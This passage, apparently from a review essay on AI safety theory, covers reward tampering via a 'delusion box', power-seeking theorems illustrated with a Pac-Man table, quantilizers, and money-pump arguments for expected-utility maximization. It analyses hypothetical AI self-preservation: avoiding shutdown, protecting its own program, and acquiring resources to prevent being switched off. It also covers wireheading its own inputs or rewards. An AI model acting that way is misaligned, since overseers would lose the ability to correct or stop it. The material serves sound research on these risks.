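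Marklund and colleagues also suggest that this could lead an AI to avoid being shut down. If people want it to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards each step toward shutdown, the AI may stay on to keep collecting those rewards. The case is hypothetical, and they expect their definition of the mixture to be too strict for most real reward functions. Still, the Atari agent shows that the failure can occur when the mixture isn't exact and the agent is an ordinary trained policy.

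### Control over inputs and rewards

In the results so far, the agent raises a flawed score by changing the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines agents that can instead change what they observe. These agents closely resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the reward it receives. Their environment contains a "delusion box", which gives an agent direct control over its own inputs. In a second stage, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau compare agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge.

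LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains that the reward-seeking agent would use the box because the agent's utility depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them with whatever input indicates the highest reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and cleaning a room earns 0.8 per step, the agent would prefer a box that supplies 1 per step, however dirty the room becomes.

Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its own program. This makes sense because once the box supplies the highest reward, the agent mainly needs to protect its ability to keep receiving it. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected, presumably because feeding itself chosen inputs would teach it nothing about the world.

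A maximizer with a different utility function can avoid the box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that an agent's utility depend on its model of the environment instead of on its inputs. Such an agent would predict that using the box leaves the room dirty, so it would give that plan a low score.

One worry is that this requires an accurate model. The same work replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer about prediction errors, but it doesn't address an agent that predicts events correctly and has a utility function that counts the wrong ones, such as an AI that values pictures of diamonds.

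An agent's beliefs about its reward also matter. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews arguments that generally intelligent reinforcement learners like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to intervene in the provision of their reward. It then describes an agent that seeks reward but lacks this incentive. The agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. Under a formal assumption that the paper also examines empirically, the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no reason to change that world.

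The arguments about inputs and rewards therefore combine several assumptions, and different systems fail different ones.

| What the argument assumes about the agent | A system that fails the assumption |
|---|---|
| It chooses actions by predicting their consequences | The robot that learned to bin cans |
| It wants the reward or input itself | A maximizer whose utility depends on its model of the world |
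| Its model includes the mechanism that produces the reward | AlphaZero |
| It expects that interfering would raise its reward | The agent that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe |
| It always takes the plan with the highest predicted reward | A satisficer that can reach its threshold by doing its task |

A modern language model could meet the first, third and fourth assumptions in some settings, because it can plan and has a concept of a grader. Experiments on trained models leave the second uncertain, and the few models that have tampered with their reward functions did so rarely. The last assumption matters less than it may seem, because a satisficer can reach its threshold through the box as well as through honest work.

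### Counting the goals that favour survival

Controlling a reward is only one reason for an agent to want power, since staying in operation and keeping options open help it achieve many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about such tendencies that doesn't require the agent to be a maximizer.

They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. The table shows what three kinds of player do under each order. The minimizer picks the worst outcome, and the satisficer picks at random from all outcomes worth at least 3.

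| Ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Dies | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 10, 0, 5 | Dies | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 5, 10, 0 | Survives | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 5, 0, 10 | Survives | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 0, 10, 5 | Survives | Dies | Survives |
| 0, 5, 10 | Survives | Dies | Survives |

The maximizer and the minimizer survive under four of the six orders. The satisficer's chance of survival, averaged over the six, is also two in three. All three players survive more often than not because two of the three outcomes require survival and only one requires death. Turner and Tadepalli write that the satisficer strictly favours survival in two-thirds of the cases, but in their figures it does so in two of the six orders and is evenly split in the other four.

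The general result depends on a property they call retargetability. Let θ stand for the settings that direct a decision rule, such as a utility function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement of the settings that works on every θ for which the rule favours A, and makes it favour B instead. In the Pac-Man example, exchanging the utilities of the ghost and the cherry does this for a maximizer. If n different rearrangements work, and together they never produce the same settings twice, then among all the rearrangements of any θ,

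(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

The proof works by counting settings. Each setting that favours A corresponds to n settings that favour B, and none of these is counted twice. If 500 outcomes require survival and one requires death, at least 500 times as many settings favour survival as favour death.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency holds for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options, if the larger set of options contains enough copies of the smaller one. It is therefore not limited to argmax. A rule that always goes left is an exception, because changing its settings doesn't change its choice.

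The result also covers quantilizers, but only those whose base distribution makes all the options equally likely. Jessica Taylor's safety guarantee relies on a base that people trust, and such a base can reverse the tendency. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off or keep running in one of two ways. Its base imitates a cooperative person, and gives being switched off a probability of 98 percent and each way of running on a probability of 1 percent. If the AI samples from the top half of this distribution, it keeps running at most 4 percent of the time, however its utility function ranks the three options.

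### From possible goals to trained agents

Retargetability concerns possible settings, and the theorem gives every rearrangement equal weight. But the goals that developers choose and that training produces aren't random. Suppose developers train 100 assistants, and 95 of them rank shutting down on request above everything else. Most of these assistants will shut down on request, even though most rearrangements of their utilities would favour staying on. Predicting what trained systems will do requires knowing which goals training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't provide this.

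The count over all rearrangements bears more directly on specification failure if mistakes in specifying a goal scatter widely over the possible goals, since most of the resulting goals might then favour keeping options open. If the mistakes stay close to what the designers wanted, as when an AI comes to value quartz instead of diamonds, the count is less relevant than how the mistaken goal ranks the AI's options.

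Turner and Tadepalli state in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. They can avoid this assumption by applying the theorem to the training process itself, with the reward function as the setting and the trained policy's behavior as the outcome. The theorem then applies if changing the reward function would redirect the policies that training produces.

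Some training processes fail this condition. In Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room because it did not explore well enough. No rearrangement of the rewards for collecting items would make it leave. Similarly, raising the reward for a lever that the can-binning robot never presses changes nothing. Turner and Tadepalli think that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is easier to retarget. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a method is useful partly because it can teach many different tasks.

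This seems plausible, and it makes the result more relevant to capable systems than to early ones. It also matters whether the settings redirect immediate actions or distant outcomes, because a process that can train any immediate action can't necessarily train any distant outcome. If only one of five actions keeps a player alive, most rewards for single actions will favour the four that kill it. Similarly, a car driven to a random destination stays on the road, unlike one whose wheel is turned at random.

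In these results, a policy seeks "power" in a technical sense if it moves to states from which an optimal agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. Under this definition, a policy that leaves the first room of a game can be seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss real agents that take power from people, but they present this step as speculation and say that their results don't prove people will build such agents.

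### Money pumps

If capable agents had to become maximizers, it would matter less which theorems cover satisficers or agents that act on trained habits. One argument that they must is that agents choosing in any other way can be exploited. This argument relies on pressure from outside the agent, unlike Armstrong's argument that a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximizer.

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny each time it trades for something it prefers. After three trades it has its apple back and is three pennies poorer. A trader could repeat this until the agent ran out of money, which is why philosophers call the arrangement a money pump.

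*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) reconstructs the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will avoid such losses by maximizing expected utility. The argument starts from a theorem about preferences that satisfy four axioms. These are preferences between options, each of which is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent.
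- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both options carry the same chance of giving it C instead.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it had a utility function and probabilities and always took the option with the highest expected utility, though it need not calculate anything. The argument also assumes that an agent that violates an axiom can suffer a guaranteed loss, and that developers and competition will make AGI too competent to accept one. It is of practical use only if its conclusion helps people predict what AGI will do. Bales rejects both assumptions and denies that the conclusion helps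 with prediction, though he thinks weaker versions of these three claims may hold.

Bales objects to the claim about guaranteed losses because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that prefers A to C but will pay a penny to avoid any chance of C, whether it is 10 percent or one in a trillion. Paying may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because it does reduce the risk. Bales suggests that researchers could drop continuity or adopt it as a simplifying assumption, so the gap does little damage to the overall case. Elliott Thornley also disputes the money pump for completeness in the case of AGI, though Bales suspects that this money pump succeeds as a claim about behaviour.

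The claim about competence is more important. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member's own preferences are transitive. Suppose Alice prefers plan X to Y and Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X and X to Y. Then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies keep majority voting either because nobody exploits it much or because its benefits outweigh the losses.

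Bales gives similar reasons for doubting that an AI would become immune to money pumps. Circular preferences do an agent no harm unless somebody discovers them, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. An AI that satisfies every axiom can still lose its money to a fraudster or a better-informed investor. Satisfying the axioms everywhere is also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, and the effort could go into other abilities. He concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. Neither this judgment nor the argument for maximization is backed by measurements.

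A satisficer may face little pressure to maximize. If it wants at least 9 paperclips and has 12, a trader may persuade it to exchange them for 9, but it won't accept fewer when it can keep what it has. The trader gains three paperclips, and the satisficer still has what it wanted. Losing the three paperclips could put the satisficer at a disadvantage if it later needed them to compete with a rival, so the pressure to maximize depends on the competition it faces.

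Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that making AI competent will push it closer to expected-utility maximization. The push should be strongest in situations that the AI often encounters and in which others can actually exploit it. For example, a coding agent that thousands of people use might stop making choices that regularly lose money but still have inconsistent preferences about situations it has never encountered.

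### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Even if the money-pump argument fully succeeded, it would not let us predict much about an agent's behavior. An agent that pays a penny per trade to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple can still be maximizing expected utility, although its preferences seem circular. It may prefer a banana at the time of the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If its utility function takes account of the time, the agent gets what it wants from each trade and loses nothing it values more by spending the three pennies.

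Bales points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. An agent is a maximizer of the function that assigns positive utility to every action it actually takes and zero to everything else. The robot that bins cans maximizes a function that gives 1 whenever it bins a can in circumstances where it would in fact do so. A satisficer maximizes a function that values all acceptable options equally and all others less. Learning only that an AI maximizes expected utility therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour, including harmless behaviour.

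A maximizer still differs from a satisficer once the utility function is fixed. An agent that accepts 9 paperclips when it could have 12 does not maximize the number of paperclips, although it maximizes something else. Russell's argument, the theorem on omitted attributes and the results on proxy rewards all fix a utility function in advance. They have implications about the world because they specify what the function depends on and what the agent can do.

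Predicting an AI's behaviour in the same way would require restricting both the utility functions it might have and its probabilities. Bales mentions utility functions that cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. An agent that gains one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, anywhere and at any time, could always win more games with more computers and more time, so it would have reasons to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. Those reasons would be much weaker if it wanted only to win its current game.

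An argument that AGI will seek resources therefore needs evidence that the AGI's goals will be broad, and the axioms don't provide any. Bales suggests that studying current training methods might help, or finding reasons to expect simple utility functions. He also suspects that once researchers know enough about an AI's likely goals, they may learn more from those goals than from the mathematics of expected utility.

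The axioms also don't connect the utility function to the specification. An AI could satisfy all four and maximize the number of diamonds, the number of pictures of diamonds, or the reward it receives. Training might make its choices more consistent without making it pursue its grader's output.
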